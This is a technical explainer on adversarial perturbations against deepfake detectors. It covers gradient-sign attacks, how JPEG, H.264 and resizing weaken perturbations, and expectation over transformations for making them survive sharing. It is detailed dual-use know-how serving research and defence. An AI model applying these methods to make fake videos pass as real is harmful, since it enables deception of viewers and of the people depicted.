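# Expectation over transformations and adversarial examples that survive video compression

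## Adversarial examples and deepfake detectors

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong while a human viewer notices little or nothing. The alteration is called the perturbation. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give the best-known example in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph of a panda that the image classifier GoogLeNet recognised correctly and shifted its pixel values by one level out of 255, the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. GoogLeNet then labelled the picture a gibbon with high confidence.

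A deepfake is a video in which a neural network has replaced or altered someone's face, and a deepfake detector is a classifier that labels a face image or video real or fake. Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Deepfakes*, added a perturbation to each frame of uncompressed fake videos and got leading detectors to label nearly all the frames real. Almost all videos on the internet are compressed, however, and compression changes the pixel values on which a perturbation depends. The usual method for trying to make a perturbation survive compression is expectation over transformations (EOT), which optimises the perturbation for its average effect over many randomly altered copies of the image.

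### Why small changes are enough

Goodfellow and colleagues explain the effect with a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the products. If every pixel value shifts by a small amount ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the total rises by ε·m·n, where n is the number of pixel values and m is the average magnitude of the weights. A colour image 256 pixels square has 196,608 values. If m is 0.01 and ε is 1/255, the step used on the panda, the total rises by about 7.7. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out, typically changing the total by about 0.02. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that designers make them behave almost linearly because this makes them easier to train.

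The limit ε is the L∞ budget, the largest change the attacker may make to any single pixel value. With a budget of 8/255, a pixel value of 100 may range from 92 to 108. The attacker may change any number of pixels, and usually changes almost all of them. The budget is only a crude measure of visibility, since the same shift shows more on a smooth cheek than in hair, but it is easy to compute and most of the literature uses it.

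Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the detector. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole detector, including its weights, and can calculate how each pixel affects the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the internals, but can send the detector many slightly different images and watch how its answers change, or compute the perturbation on a different model. The second method can work because a perturbation that fools one model often fools another. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) lists this transferability among the basic properties of adversarial examples. Some published experiments fall between the two categories. The black-box attacker of Hussain and colleagues cannot see inside the classifier, but knows which face tracker the detector uses and receives exact probabilities for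 every query, which is much more information than most outsiders would get.

### How a video detector works

A typical detector handles a video one frame at a time, in six steps.

1. Find the face. A face tracker locates the face in the frame and draws a box around it.
2. Crop. The detector keeps the box, often with a margin, and throws away the rest of the frame.
3. Resize the crop to the fixed dimensions that the classifier accepts.
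4. Normalise, that is, rescale the pixel values to the range that the classifier met in training.
5. Classify. A neural network produces two raw scores, or logits, one for "fake" and one for "real". A function called softmax turns them into probabilities, and the higher one decides the label.
6. Combine the scores of the frames into a verdict on the video.

Cropping the frame around the face can make a detector much more accurate. *FaceForensics++* (Rössler, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2019) compared detectors built on XceptionNet, a general-purpose image network. In the first version of the study, on lightly compressed video, the detector classified 97.5% of images correctly when given a crop 1.3 times the size of the tracked face, and 80.6% when given the whole frame.

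Step 6 has no standard form. Rössler and colleagues omit it and count correctly classified frames. Hussain and colleagues also measure attack success per frame for these detectors, so a rate of 60% does not mean that 60% of the videos would pass as real. Either all of the videos or none of them might pass, depending on how a detector combines its results for individual frames.

Sequence-based detectors replace step 5 with a classifier that takes several face crops at once and detects patterns across time as well as across the image, such as a flicker that no single frame would reveal. Some use a recurrent network, which processes the frames in order, and others use a 3D convolutional network, whose filters extend over height, width and time. Hussain and colleagues attacked a 3D convolutional network that takes seven crops spaced a fifteenth of a second apart, so each classification uses less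 than half a second of video. An attacker has to alter all seven frames so that together they mislead the classifier.

Two datasets recur in this research. FaceForensics++, which Rössler and colleagues assembled, contains 1,000 YouTube videos and 4,000 fakes made from them with four manipulation methods, in lightly and heavily compressed versions. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) describes a set of 128,154 clips, 104,500 of them fake, all featuring paid actors who agreed to the face swaps. The dataset accompanied a public competition with 2,114 teams. NTechLab, which placed third, released the seven-frame detector just described with its trained weights, so an attacker could plausibly have white-box access to a competitive detector.

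### A gradient-sign attack

The white-box attack of Hussain and colleagues is a good one to go through, because most later attacks are variations on it. It needs a number that measures how far the detector is from making the desired mistake. They use the margin loss

loss(x) = max(Z_fake(x) − Z_real(x), 0)

where x is the face crop and Z_fake and Z_real are the two logits. If the detector gives a crop 4 for "fake" and 1 for "real", the loss is 3. Once "real" draws level, the loss is zero.

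The attacker runs the crop through the detector, computes the loss, and then works backwards through the network to find its gradient, which gives for every pixel value the direction in which the loss grows. Only the sign of the gradient counts. Each pixel value moves a small fixed distance α in the opposite direction, and any value that has strayed more than ε from the original returns to the edge of the budget. Then the cycle starts again from the altered crop:

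xᵢ = clip( xᵢ₋₁ − α · sign(∇loss(xᵢ₋₁)) )

Here x₀ is the original crop, ∇loss is the gradient, and clip enforces the L∞ budget around x₀. Hussain and colleagues print the clip around the single step, which would not bound the total perturbation. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes clipping the result of the step, which fits the stated budget. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues is the same method with a single step of size ε. Carlini and Wagner note that it was meant to be fast, not to find the smallest perturbation; the iterative version does better.

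Hussain and colleagues set α to 1/255 and ε to 16/255 and allowed at most 100 steps, stopping as soon as the label flipped. They also wrote the resizing and normalising steps in a form that gradients can pass through. Without that, the attacker would know how to change the classifier's input but not the face in the frame. The attacker then puts the altered face back into its bounding box and moves on to the next frame.

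The attack seldom took 100 steps. Against XceptionNet, the largest change to any pixel value in a frame averaged 0.004, which is almost exactly 1/255, so most frames must have flipped after one step. Stopping this early has a drawback for the attacker. The margin loss is zero once the score for "real" equals the score for "fake", so the optimisation stops there and the frame may be only barely misclassified. Carlini and Wagner's more general form of the loss, which *Feature Distillation* (2018) reproduces, has an adjustable parameter κ, and the optimisation continues until the desired class leads by κ. With two classes and κ set to zero, it reduces to the formula above.

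### What happens when someone shares the video

These calculations apply to exact pixel values, which the detector may never receive. Social networks and video sites commonly compress uploads with H.264, which is why Rössler and colleagues chose that codec for their dataset. Re-encoding decodes the video and compresses it again, rounding off fine detail. Hussain and colleagues measured the effect by saving their altered videos as MJPEG, which stores every frame as a separate JPEG image. The attack success rate against XceptionNet fell from 99.85% of frames to 58.46%.

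Re-encoding can also hurt the detector, because it blurs the traces that face manipulation leaves. In the first version of the *FaceForensics++* study, XceptionNet's accuracy with no attacker present fell from 99.4% on raw video to 85.5% under heavy compression, and the accuracy of a detector based on hand-designed features fell from 97.6% to 56.4%, not far above guessing.

### JPEG as a defence, 2016 to 2018

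Researchers on ordinary image classification had noticed the fragility of perturbations earlier and hoped to turn it into a defence: compress every incoming image, then classify it. Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, ran the single-step attack on photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, and saved the results as JPEGs at quality 75. One picture shows the pattern well. The classifier was 99% sure that it showed an agama, a kind of lizard. After a perturbation of 1/255 it was 93% sure of a rock crab, and after compression 96% sure of an agama again. Over the whole validation set, against an accuracy of 58% on the untouched images, the results were these:

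| Change to each pixel value | Correct after the attack | Correct after attack and JPEG |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 23% | 48% |
| 5/255 | 11% | 26% |
| 10/255 | 9% | 17% |

Compression undid most of the damage from the smallest perturbation but rather little from the larger ones, which were still barely visible. As a control, Dziugaite and colleagues took the changes that JPEG compression had made to each attacked image, shuffled them randomly across the pixels, and added them to the attacked image instead. Accuracy at 1/255 dropped to 7% rather than recovering. In the linear picture, this may be because random noise leaves the carefully aligned shifts in place and adds to them, whereas compression removes some of them. Dziugaite and colleagues left the explanation open.

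Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2017), in *Keeping the Bad Guys Out*, varied the strength of the compression. Stronger compression removed more of the attack up to a point, after which the damage from JPEG itself caused the classifier to make errors. They also tested DeepFool, which looks for the smallest perturbation that will change an image's predicted class. On small images, its success rate fell sharply even at JPEG quality 100, where rounding is minimal. They suspected that JPEG's coarser storage of colour was the cause. An attack that only just crosses the boundary between classes is evidently easy to reverse. Their most striking result was a rise in accuracy under the single-step attack from 29% to 80%. They obtained it by combining 81 votes per image from nine classifiers retrained at different JPEG qualities, so it does not measure the effect of JPEG alone.

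A year later, *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (Aydemir, Temizel and Taşkaya Temizel, 2018) included an iterative attack with a budget of 15/255, which cut accuracy to 1.6%. Fairly strong JPEG compression raised accuracy to 45.2%, but the mildest setting tested raised it only to 3.1%. The iterative attack did much more harm than the single-step one but was easier to undo if the compression was strong enough.

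In each of these recoveries, the attacker computed the perturbation without accounting for compression. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) made this condition explicit in some of their tests in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, where the attacker knew the classifier's weights but not that the defender would crop, rescale or compress the image first. The transformations removed part of the attack. Averaging the predictions over 30 random crops gave the right label for 40 to 60% of attacked images, against an expected maximum of 76%.

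JPEG compression had looked like an obstacle to adversarial attacks partly because its rounding step has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, which leaves a gradient-based attack with nothing to follow. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine recent defences against white-box attacks, found that seven relied on hiding or breaking the gradient, and developed techniques to get around them. Shin and Song replaced JPEG's rounding with a smooth approximation and optimised through it. Their perturbations resisted compression to some extent, but *Improving the JPEG-resistance of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition by Interpolation Smoothing* (2024) notes that the attacker had to know the JPEG quality setting in advance, which is difficult on a platform that someone else runs. Even so, compression alone has not counted as a serious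 defence since these attacks, at least against an attacker who plans for it.

People also add perturbations to their own photographs to protect them from face swapping and similar misuse, and these perturbations need to survive the same compression when the photographs are posted. *Low-Mid Adversarial Perturbation against Unauthorized Face Recognition System* (2022) criticises two earlier protective tools for disregarding JPEG and designs a perturbation to withstand it, so that a recognition system cannot match the posted face to a stored one. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) applies the idea to DreamBooth, which teaches an image generator one person's likeness from a few pictures. There the person in the photograph computes the perturbation, and the would-be maker of the deepfake benefits if JPEG removes it.

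## What compression and resizing do to a small perturbation

A lossy codec saves space by discarding detail that viewers are unlikely to notice, and an invisible perturbation consists of that kind of detail. Some of the perturbation still survives, and how much depends on its shape as well as its size. JPEG is the simplest case. Video codecs add several steps, but *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* (Bistroń and Piotrowski, 2026) places them in the same family as JPEG because both round off the frequency content of small blocks of pixels. The paper studies faint hidden watermarks that a decoder must read after the image has circulated, and these face the same losses as a perturbation.

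### JPEG step by step

1. Convert the colours. The encoder turns the red, green and blue values of each pixel into one brightness value (luma) and two colour-difference values (chroma).
2. Subsample the chroma. Most encoders halve its resolution in both directions, since the eye sees less fine detail in colour than in brightness.
3. Divide each channel into blocks of 8×8 values.
4. Apply the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which rewrites the 64 values of a block as a weighted sum of 64 fixed wave patterns, from a flat one to a fine chequerboard. The weights are the coefficients.
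5. Divide each coefficient by its quantisation step and round the result to the nearest whole number.
6. Pack these whole numbers into a file without further loss.

The decoder multiplies each number by its quantization step, reverses the transform, enlarges the chroma, and converts the result back to red, green and blue. Almost all of the loss occurs in steps 2 and 5.

Step 2, the chroma subsampling, matters more for perturbations than for photographs. If an attack raises a pixel's red and blue values by 4 and lowers its green by 4, the luma falls by only 0.7 while the two chroma values rise by 2.7 and 3.3, so most of the change is in colour. Luo, Talebi and colleagues (2020), in *The Rate-Distortion-Accuracy Tradeoff*, implement the subsampling as an average over each 2×2 group of pixels. If neighbouring pixels move in opposite directions, as they often do in a perturbation, the average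 cancels the colour change before any rounding. This fits the suspicion of Das and colleagues that coarse colour storage defeated DeepFool at JPEG quality 100.

### One pattern that survives and one that does not

For a block with values f(x, y), the DCT coefficient at horizontal frequency u and vertical frequency v is

F(u, v) = ¼ · C(u) · C(v) · Σₓ Σᵧ f(x, y) · cos((2x+1)uπ/16) · cos((2y+1)vπ/16)

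where x, y, u and v run from 0 to 7, and C is 1/√2 for frequency zero and 1 otherwise. Take a luma perturbation that shifts every row of the block by 4, 3.4, 2.3, 0.8, −0.8, −2.3, −3.4 and −4 levels. This is half a wave, the lowest horizontal frequency, and its only non-zero coefficient is F(1, 0), at about 23. Now take a perturbation that also peaks at 4 levels but alternates as fast as possible in both directions. Its only coefficient is F(7, 7), at about 17.

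The steps come from a table of 64 numbers that the encoder stores in the file. CCITT (1992), the standards committee that published JPEG, printed a luminance table as an example, and common software adopted it as "quality 50". If the image's own coefficient is zero at both frequencies, the two perturbations fare as follows:

| | Lowest horizontal frequency | Highest frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of the perturbation | 23 | 17 |
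| Quantisation step | 11 | 99 |
| Coefficient divided by step | 2.1 | 0.17 |
| After rounding | 2 | 0 |
| Coefficient after decoding | 22 | 0 |

The slow wave comes back almost intact, with a peak of 3.8 levels instead of 4, and the fast one disappears.

CCITT adds that halving all the steps usually gives an image nearly indistinguishable from the original. This corresponds to quality 75 in common software, the setting Dziugaite and colleagues used. The last step is then about 50, and the fast pattern still rounds to zero. If the pattern is twice as strong, its coefficient is 33, which rounds up to one whole step and is decoded as 50, about 50% stronger than the attacker made it. A larger perturbation can therefore survive rounding that removes a smaller one completely, which may partly explain why JPEG undid so little of the damage from Dziugaite and colleagues' stronger attacks.

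Both examples put the whole perturbation into a single coefficient. Random shifts of plus or minus 4 levels spread it over all 64 coefficients, each with a typical size of only 4. The smallest step in the quality-50 table is 10, so a coefficient needs to reach 5 to survive on its own, and most of the noise rounds to zero even at low frequencies. *Feature Distillation* also derives an upper limit of 8ε on each coefficient of a perturbation with an L∞ budget of ε. A step larger than 16ε therefore always rounds the coefficient to zero if the image contributes nothing to it. For a budget of 4 levels, that threshold is 64, and 25 of the 64 steps in the table are larger.

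### How the image's own coefficients change the outcome

The DCT is linear, so the coefficients of the image and the perturbation add up, and the encoder rounds the sum. The result can change considerably when the image coefficient is near a rounding threshold. In the next table, "change" is the difference between the decoded coefficient with the perturbation and the decoded coefficient without it.

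| Step | Perturbation | Image coefficient | Decoded without | Decoded with | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 99 | 17 | 40 | 0 | 99 | 99 |
| 99 | 17 | 60 | 99 | 99 | 0 |
| 11 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 22 | 22 |
| 11 | 23 | 5 | 0 | 33 | 33 |

In the second row, compression turns an invisible pattern into one that peaks at about 24 levels. The rounding error can be larger than the perturbation that caused it, which *Feature Distillation* gives as a reason why simple quantisation is an unreliable filter.

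Photographs have little energy at the highest frequencies, so most of their coefficients there lie close to zero, where adding a perturbation coefficient of 17 has no effect after rounding to a multiple of 99. If the image coefficients were spread evenly between the multiples of 99, adding 17 would change the rounded value of about one in six by 99, and the average change would still be 17. Rounding would then make the perturbation erratic without weakening it on average. The loss therefore depends on the content, and should be greater on a smooth cheek than in hair or a patterned shirt.

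Earlier compression also affects whether a perturbation survives. If the image was already saved with the same quantization steps and block grid, its coefficients lie at or near whole multiples of the step, midway between the rounding thresholds. Compressing it again then removes any perturbation coefficient smaller than half a step, whatever the image shows. *Feature Distillation* uses this in a defence that compresses images before an attacker has access to them. Cropping or resizing the image between the two compressions shifts the block grid, so the coefficients no longer sit near those multiples.

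### Whether perturbations are mostly fine detail

*MetaCloak-JPEG* measured how much of each coefficient's magnitude remains after JPEG encoding and decoding. At quality 50, about 80 to 90% survived in the low-frequency corner of the block and 15 to 20% in the high-frequency corner. It concludes that conventional protective perturbations fail because they concentrate their energy where JPEG destroys it. These figures agree with the arithmetic above, although they measure the survival of coefficients, and whether a perturbation survives also depends on the thresholds.

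The claim that conventional perturbations concentrate at high frequencies is less secure. *Feature Distillation* measured single-step gradient-sign perturbations and found them spread almost randomly over all 64 frequencies. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) likewise found that perturbations of a normally trained classifier were roughly uniform across frequencies. Such perturbations have more high-frequency content than natural images, whose energy is mostly at low frequencies, and this may be why many people believe adversarial examples are a high-frequency phenomenon. But a uniform perturbation also has substantial energy at low frequencies, where the quantization steps are small. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* concludes that we should not expect discarding high frequencies, by JPEG or otherwise, to stop a worst-case perturbation.

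### What H.264 adds

JPEG compresses each image independently. H.264 predicts each part of a frame from data the decoder will already have, then codes only the residual, the difference between the prediction and the actual pixels. It works in macroblocks of 16×16 pixels, which it can subdivide.

Prediction within a frame fills a block by extending the pixels above and to the left of it, for instance by continuing the row above downwards or using their average. Prediction between frames, called motion compensation, copies an area from another decoded frame. Faces and cameras move, so the encoder searches for the best-matching area and records its displacement as a motion vector, to a quarter of a pixel. Where the match is good enough, the encoder can skip the macroblock, sending neither a residual nor a motion vector, and the decoder copies the area that the neighbouring vectors point to.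 After reconstruction, a deblocking filter smooths small jumps at the edges of blocks. Later frames are predicted from the smoothed result, so any change the filter makes can carry forward.

The residual goes through a transform much like the DCT, on blocks of 4×4 pixels (or 8×8 in some versions of the format), and the encoder divides and rounds the coefficients as in JPEG. A quantisation parameter from 0 to 51 sets the step. Vcodex's *H.264/AVC 4x4 Transform and Quantization*, a technical note from a video-compression consultancy, lists the steps for parameters 0 to 5 and gives the rule for the rest:

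step(QP) = step(QP mod 6) · 2^⌊QP/6⌋

The quantization step doubles each time the quantization parameter rises by 6. FaceForensics++ uses a parameter of 23 for its lightly compressed videos, which gives a step of about 9, and 40 for its heavily compressed videos, which gives a step of about 64.

Half a wave across a 4×4 block, again with a peak of 4 levels, has a coefficient of about 12. With a step of 9 it survives as 9, and with a step of 64 it rounds to zero. No 4-level perturbation can produce a coefficient above 16 in a 4×4 block, and a coefficient needs to reach 32 to survive the larger step on its own. (Large smooth areas can go through a second transform, which may preserve a uniform shift.)

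Unlike JPEG, H.264 uses the same step for every frequency unless the encoder specifies otherwise, which helps fine perturbations survive. The fastest alternating pattern in a 4×4 block, which also peaks at 4 levels, has a coefficient of about 9 and would just survive a step of 9. That is an upper estimate, because the standard specifies only how a decoder works. Encoders can round towards zero, and many drop isolated small coefficients that take more bits than they are worth. Two encoders can therefore treat the same perturbation differently at the same nominal setting. Bistroń and Piotrowski note that the damage also varies between images at a given setting, because the encoder allocates bits according to content, and that an average error rate hides this variation.

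### Perturbations computed frame by frame

The attack described earlier computes a separate perturbation for each frame. Prediction between frames could interfere with it in a way that JPEG cannot, though this is an inference from the codec's design.

Write xₜ for the clean frame at time t and δₜ for its perturbation, and let x̂ₜ₋₁ and δ̂ₜ₋₁ be what remains of the previous frame and its perturbation after decoding. If the encoder predicts frame t from the previous frame, the residual is

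(xₜ − x̂ₜ₋₁) + (δₜ − δ̂ₜ₋₁)

with the previous frame shifted by the motion vectors. The codec therefore rounds the change in the perturbation from one frame to the next. Suppose that the face is still and the perturbation is the same in both frames. The second bracket is then close to zero, and whatever survived in the first frame carries over at almost no cost. If the two perturbations are unrelated, the second bracket contains both the new one and the negative of the old one. A small quantisation step preserves most of this difference, and the new perturbation replaces the old. With a large step the difference rounds to zero or the encoder skips the block, and the decoded frame then shows the perturbation computed for its predecessor.

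The attack can still succeed, because neighbouring frames are very similar and the borrowed perturbation may work on both. It would work less well when the face is moving, because the motion vectors shift the perturbation along with the face and interpolation at fractions of a pixel blurs it. The perturbation may also change which prediction the encoder selects, but this effect is too irregular to work out on paper. By this reasoning, a perturbation that varies smoothly over time, or follows the face, should survive better than one that changes at random from frame to frame.

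Measurements support only the general point that video compression can remove small added perturbations. *Sparse Adversarial Video Attacks with Spatial Transformations* (2021) reports that frames altered only by adding a perturbation might no longer fool a video classifier after compression and decompression. Frames altered partly by slight geometric distortion survived compression better over short clips. This makes sense because a distortion moves edges that the codec has to preserve anyway, but the experiment does not separate the effect of prediction from that of rounding. The MJPEG result of Hussain and colleagues can't separate them either, because MJPEG has no prediction between frames. Encoding the same attacked videos with and without prediction between frames, using equal quantisation steps, could isolate the effect of prediction.

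### Resizing

Platforms often reduce the resolution of an upload, and the detector then resizes the face crop again. Resizing first smooths the image with a low-pass filter, which averages neighbouring pixels, and then resamples it by reading off values at the positions of the new pixels. Chroma subsampling in JPEG does this by averaging each 2×2 group of chroma values (the filter) and keeping one value per group (the resampling).

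Averaging two neighbouring pixels multiplies the strength of a wave with a period of p pixels by cos(π/p). The slow wave in the JPEG example has a period of 16 pixels and keeps 98% of its strength when the image shrinks by half. A wave with a period of 4 pixels keeps 71%, and one that alternates from pixel to pixel, with a period of 2, vanishes. Enlarging the image does not restore it, because interpolation only fills in smooth transitions between the remaining values.

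The choice of filter matters a great deal. If the software omits it and keeps every second pixel in each direction, a chequerboard of +4 and −4 becomes a uniform shift of 4 levels. This change from a fine pattern to a coarse one is called aliasing. The shift is unlikely to push the classifier the way the attacker intended, but it shows that poor resizing can alter a perturbation without removing it.

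Resizing can also shift a perturbation relative to the classifier's input. Bistroń and Piotrowski distinguish compression, which weakens a hidden signal, from geometric changes, which leave it in place but shift the positions the decoder reads. Geometric changes cause the same problem for a perturbation computed for one exact alignment of the face with the classifier's input. After a platform scales a 1920×1080 video to 1280×720, the detector's crop may start a fraction of a pixel away from its earlier position, and the face tracker may draw a slightly different box. The perturbation also falls at a new position on the codec's block grid, so different parts of it cross the rounding thresholds.

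### Estimating what a platform does

Social networks do not publish their encoding settings, and limits on automated uploads make it slow to pass a whole dataset through them. Montibeller, Shullani and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap*, estimated the settings from a small sample so that researchers could train detectors on realistic material. They uploaded a set of videos, downloaded the platform's versions, and read the new resolution and frame rate from the files. That leaves the strength of compression. The emulator expresses it as a constant rate factor (CRF), an encoder setting on the same scale as the quantisation parameter, which aims at steady quality and lets the actual steps vary with the content. For each original v and its shared version s, the estimate is

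ĉ = min{ c from 21 to 50 : bitrate(E(v, c)) ≤ bitrate(s) }

where E(v, c) is the original, encoded in H.264 at the platform's resolution with a CRF of c. In words, it is the gentlest compression that does not produce a higher bitrate than the platform did. To process a new video, the emulator looks up the output resolution for videos of the same or the nearest size, averages the CRF estimates on file for that output resolution, and encodes the video accordingly.

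The main test used FaceForensics++ videos that Marcon, Pasquini and Boato had shared on Facebook and YouTube in 2021. Montibeller and colleagues trained four convolutional networks, including XceptionNet, on unshared videos, with a separate copy for each of five manipulation methods. They then fine-tuned the networks on either videos shared on the platform or emulated ones, and tested all versions on shared videos. Without fine-tuning, the detectors caught far fewer of the shared fakes. Both kinds of fine-tuning recovered much of the loss, to a similar degree, except that emulated videos helped consistently less than real uploads for NeuralTextures fakes on YouTube. Montibeller and colleagues suspect that the fixed decision threshold of 0.5 caused this, since the same detectors did better on unmanipulated videos.

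They repeated the experiment with fresh uploads in 2025. The emulation worked well for BlueSky, where they could share 140 validation videos per class. Results were less consistent for Facebook and YouTube, where upload limits restricted them to 50. They tested random subsets of the 2021 uploads at 1280×720 and found that the CRF estimates stabilize with about 30 videos per resolution. In 2025 they had at most 26 videos for any one resolution on Facebook and YouTube.

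This is good evidence that the emulator reproduces what matters for training a detector, but weaker evidence that its pixels match the platform's, because the method matches bitrates and two encoders can spend the same number of bits differently. The average CRF also hides differences between videos that Montibeller and colleagues call substantial. A perturbation depends on individual rounding decisions, so it may be more sensitive to these discrepancies than a detector is. The experiments did not include adversarial perturbations.

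On the Facebook videos, detectors trained only on unshared material missed many more fakes than the other detectors, but recognised real videos about equally well. Sharing a fake can therefore get it labelled real without any attack. A study that perturbs fakes, re-encodes them and counts how many pass as real has to subtract those that would have passed without the perturbation. Otherwise, it will attribute the codec's effect to the perturbation.

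*A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result* (2026) also recommends training detectors on real compression levels. It tested a detector with extra components for analysing frequencies and resisting compression. In a single training run at a CRF of 40, this detector's AUC, a measure of how well its scores separate real from fake, was 3.66 points lower than that of a plain network with the same backbone. The data had gone through H.264 only once, so the study did not test videos that have passed through several platforms and codecs, as those in circulation often have.

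## Optimising over a distribution of transformations

An attacker who posts a video cannot know exactly which encoder settings, output size and face crop will be applied to it. EOT treats these as random, so the attacker specifies a distribution of transformations, for instance a resize by a random factor followed by a slight blur, and averages the attack objective over it. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method to make physical objects that would fool a classifier from any angle, because ordinary perturbations often stopped working when the camera moved.

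### The objective

An ordinary white-box attack on an image x solves

maximise log P(y | x′) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ < ε

where x′ is the altered image, y is the class the attacker wants, and P(y | x′) is the probability that the classifier gives it. The pixel values of x′ must also stay in the valid range. Athalye and colleagues replace both parts with averages:

maximise E[ log P(y | t(x′)) ] subject to E[ d(t(x′), t(x)) ] < ε

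Here t is a transformation drawn at random from the distribution, E is the average over these draws, and d measures the difference between two images. The constraint applies to the expected perceived distance, which is the average difference between the two images after the transformation. This makes sense for a solid object because the attacker alters its surface texture, but people and classifiers see only pictures of it.

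A hard limit on an average distance is awkward to enforce, so they optimise a relaxed form in which distance is a penalty:

maximise E[ log P(y | t(x′)) − λ · ‖LAB(t(x′)) − LAB(t(x))‖₂ ]

LAB is a colour space in which straight-line distance roughly matches the difference that people perceive. The weight λ sets the trade-off between the attack's success and the visibility of the change. This form does not limit the change to any single pixel value, so its results are hard to compare with those of attacks that have a fixed budget, such as 8/255.

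Later work often combines the averaged objective with an L∞ budget, as do Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*. With a perturbation δ and a loss that falls as the detector moves towards "real", the problem becomes

minimise E[ loss(t(x + δ)) ] subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

The budget now applies before the transformation, to the frame that the attacker produces.

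### The algorithm step by step

1. Start with no perturbation, or with a random one inside the budget.
2. Sample K transformations from the distribution.
3. Apply each of them to the perturbed frame, which gives K different copies.
4. Run the copies through the detector and average their losses.
5. Differentiate this average back through the detector and the transformations, to find how each pixel value of the original frame affects it.
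6. Take a gradient-sign step of size α and clip the result to the budget and the valid range.
7. Discard the K transformations, sample new ones and repeat.

With K = 1 and a transformation that does nothing, this is the gradient-sign attack described earlier. Step 5 works because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, as *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* points out. Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues (2018) use this in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* to implement EOT as a wrapper around a classifier. The wrapper supplies averaged predictions and gradients, so gradient-based attacks in their software library can run on it as they would on an ordinary classifier.

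Differentiating through a transformation is easy when each output pixel is a weighted sum of input pixels, as in rotation, resizing and blurring. An input pixel with a weight of one half in an output pixel receives half of that output pixel's gradient. Athalye and colleagues treat 3D rendering the same way, because for a fixed pose each rendered pixel is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant. Codecs round values, so an attacker has to approximate their gradients. An attacker without access to the detector's gradients can estimate the averaged gradient by querying the detector.

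The choice of transformations depends on how an image is processed before it reaches the classifier. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) uses an image generator whose output resolution differs from the one most classifiers accept, so it samples a random size, a random interpolation filter and a slightly off-centre crop at each step. A deepfake detector introduces much the same variation when it crops and resizes a face.

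### A detector with two pixels

Suppose a detector's score for "real" is 6 times the first pixel value minus the second. Before the detector receives the image, a platform either leaves the image unchanged or replaces both pixels with their average, each with probability one half.

The ordinary attack uses only the score's gradient for the untouched image. This gradient is (6, −1), so the attack raises the first pixel by ε and lowers the second by ε. The score rises by 7ε, but averaging the pixels cancels both changes and removes the gain.

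For EOT, the attacker also needs the gradient through the averaging. Each output pixel is the mean of the two input pixels, so raising either input by one unit raises both outputs by a half and the score by 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. The gradient is therefore (2.5, 2.5), and the mean of the two gradients is (4.25, 0.75). Both components are positive, so EOT raises both pixels by ε.

| | Gain if untouched | Gain if averaged | Mean gain |
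|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attack (+ε, −ε) | 7ε | 0 | 3.5ε |
| EOT (+ε, +ε) | 5ε | 5ε | 5ε |

If the detector needs a gain of 4ε to change its label, only the EOT perturbation works in both cases. *DIGN* (Ye, Wang and Zhou, 2026), a paper on a defence that adds random noise to its input, gives the general rule. As long as the model is close to linear, the best shared perturbation is ε times the sign of the mean gradient, and its expected gain is ε times the sum of the magnitudes of that gradient's components, here ε(4.25 + 0.75) = 5ε. An attacker who could choose after seeing what the platform did would gain 7ε or 5ε, or 6ε on average, so having to commit to one perturbation lowers the expected gain by ε.

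EOT does worse only on the untouched image, where the gain drops from 7ε to 5ε. If crossing the detector's decision boundary requires a gain of 6ε, the ordinary attack succeeds half the time and EOT never does. This can happen because EOT optimises the average score, not the share of copies that cross the boundary. The margin loss used against deepfake detectors has the same problem. With a threshold of 6ε, its average is 3ε for the ordinary perturbation and only ε for the EOT one, so minimising it still selects the perturbation that fails both times.

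### Why random shifts produce smooth perturbations

Random shifts are a useful case because their effect can be worked out exactly for a linear model. Take a single row of pixels and a detector whose score near the image is a weighted sum, with weight g(a) at position a. Shifting the image by s places moves the pixel value at position b to position b + s, where the detector multiplies it by g(b + s). The gradient for that pixel is then g(b + s) instead of g(b). If a shift of s has probability w(s), the EOT gradient is

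ḡ(b) = Σₛ w(s) · g(b + s)

Averaging over random shifts blurs the gradient. Each value becomes an average of neighbouring values, weighted by the probabilities of the shifts, so the distribution of shifts is the blurring filter.

Suppose that the image stays in place half the time and moves one pixel left or right a quarter of the time each. A wave in the gradient with a period of p pixels keeps its shape, but its strength falls by a factor of

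½ + ½ · cos(2π/p)

A wave with a period of 16 pixels keeps 96% of its strength, and one with a period of 4 pixels keeps 50%. The finest pattern, which alternates from pixel to pixel, vanishes because a one-pixel shift reverses it, so its losses when the image moves cancel its gains when the image stays in place. A long wave hardly changes when it moves by a pixel, so its gains add up. With wider shifts, longer waves start to cancel as well.

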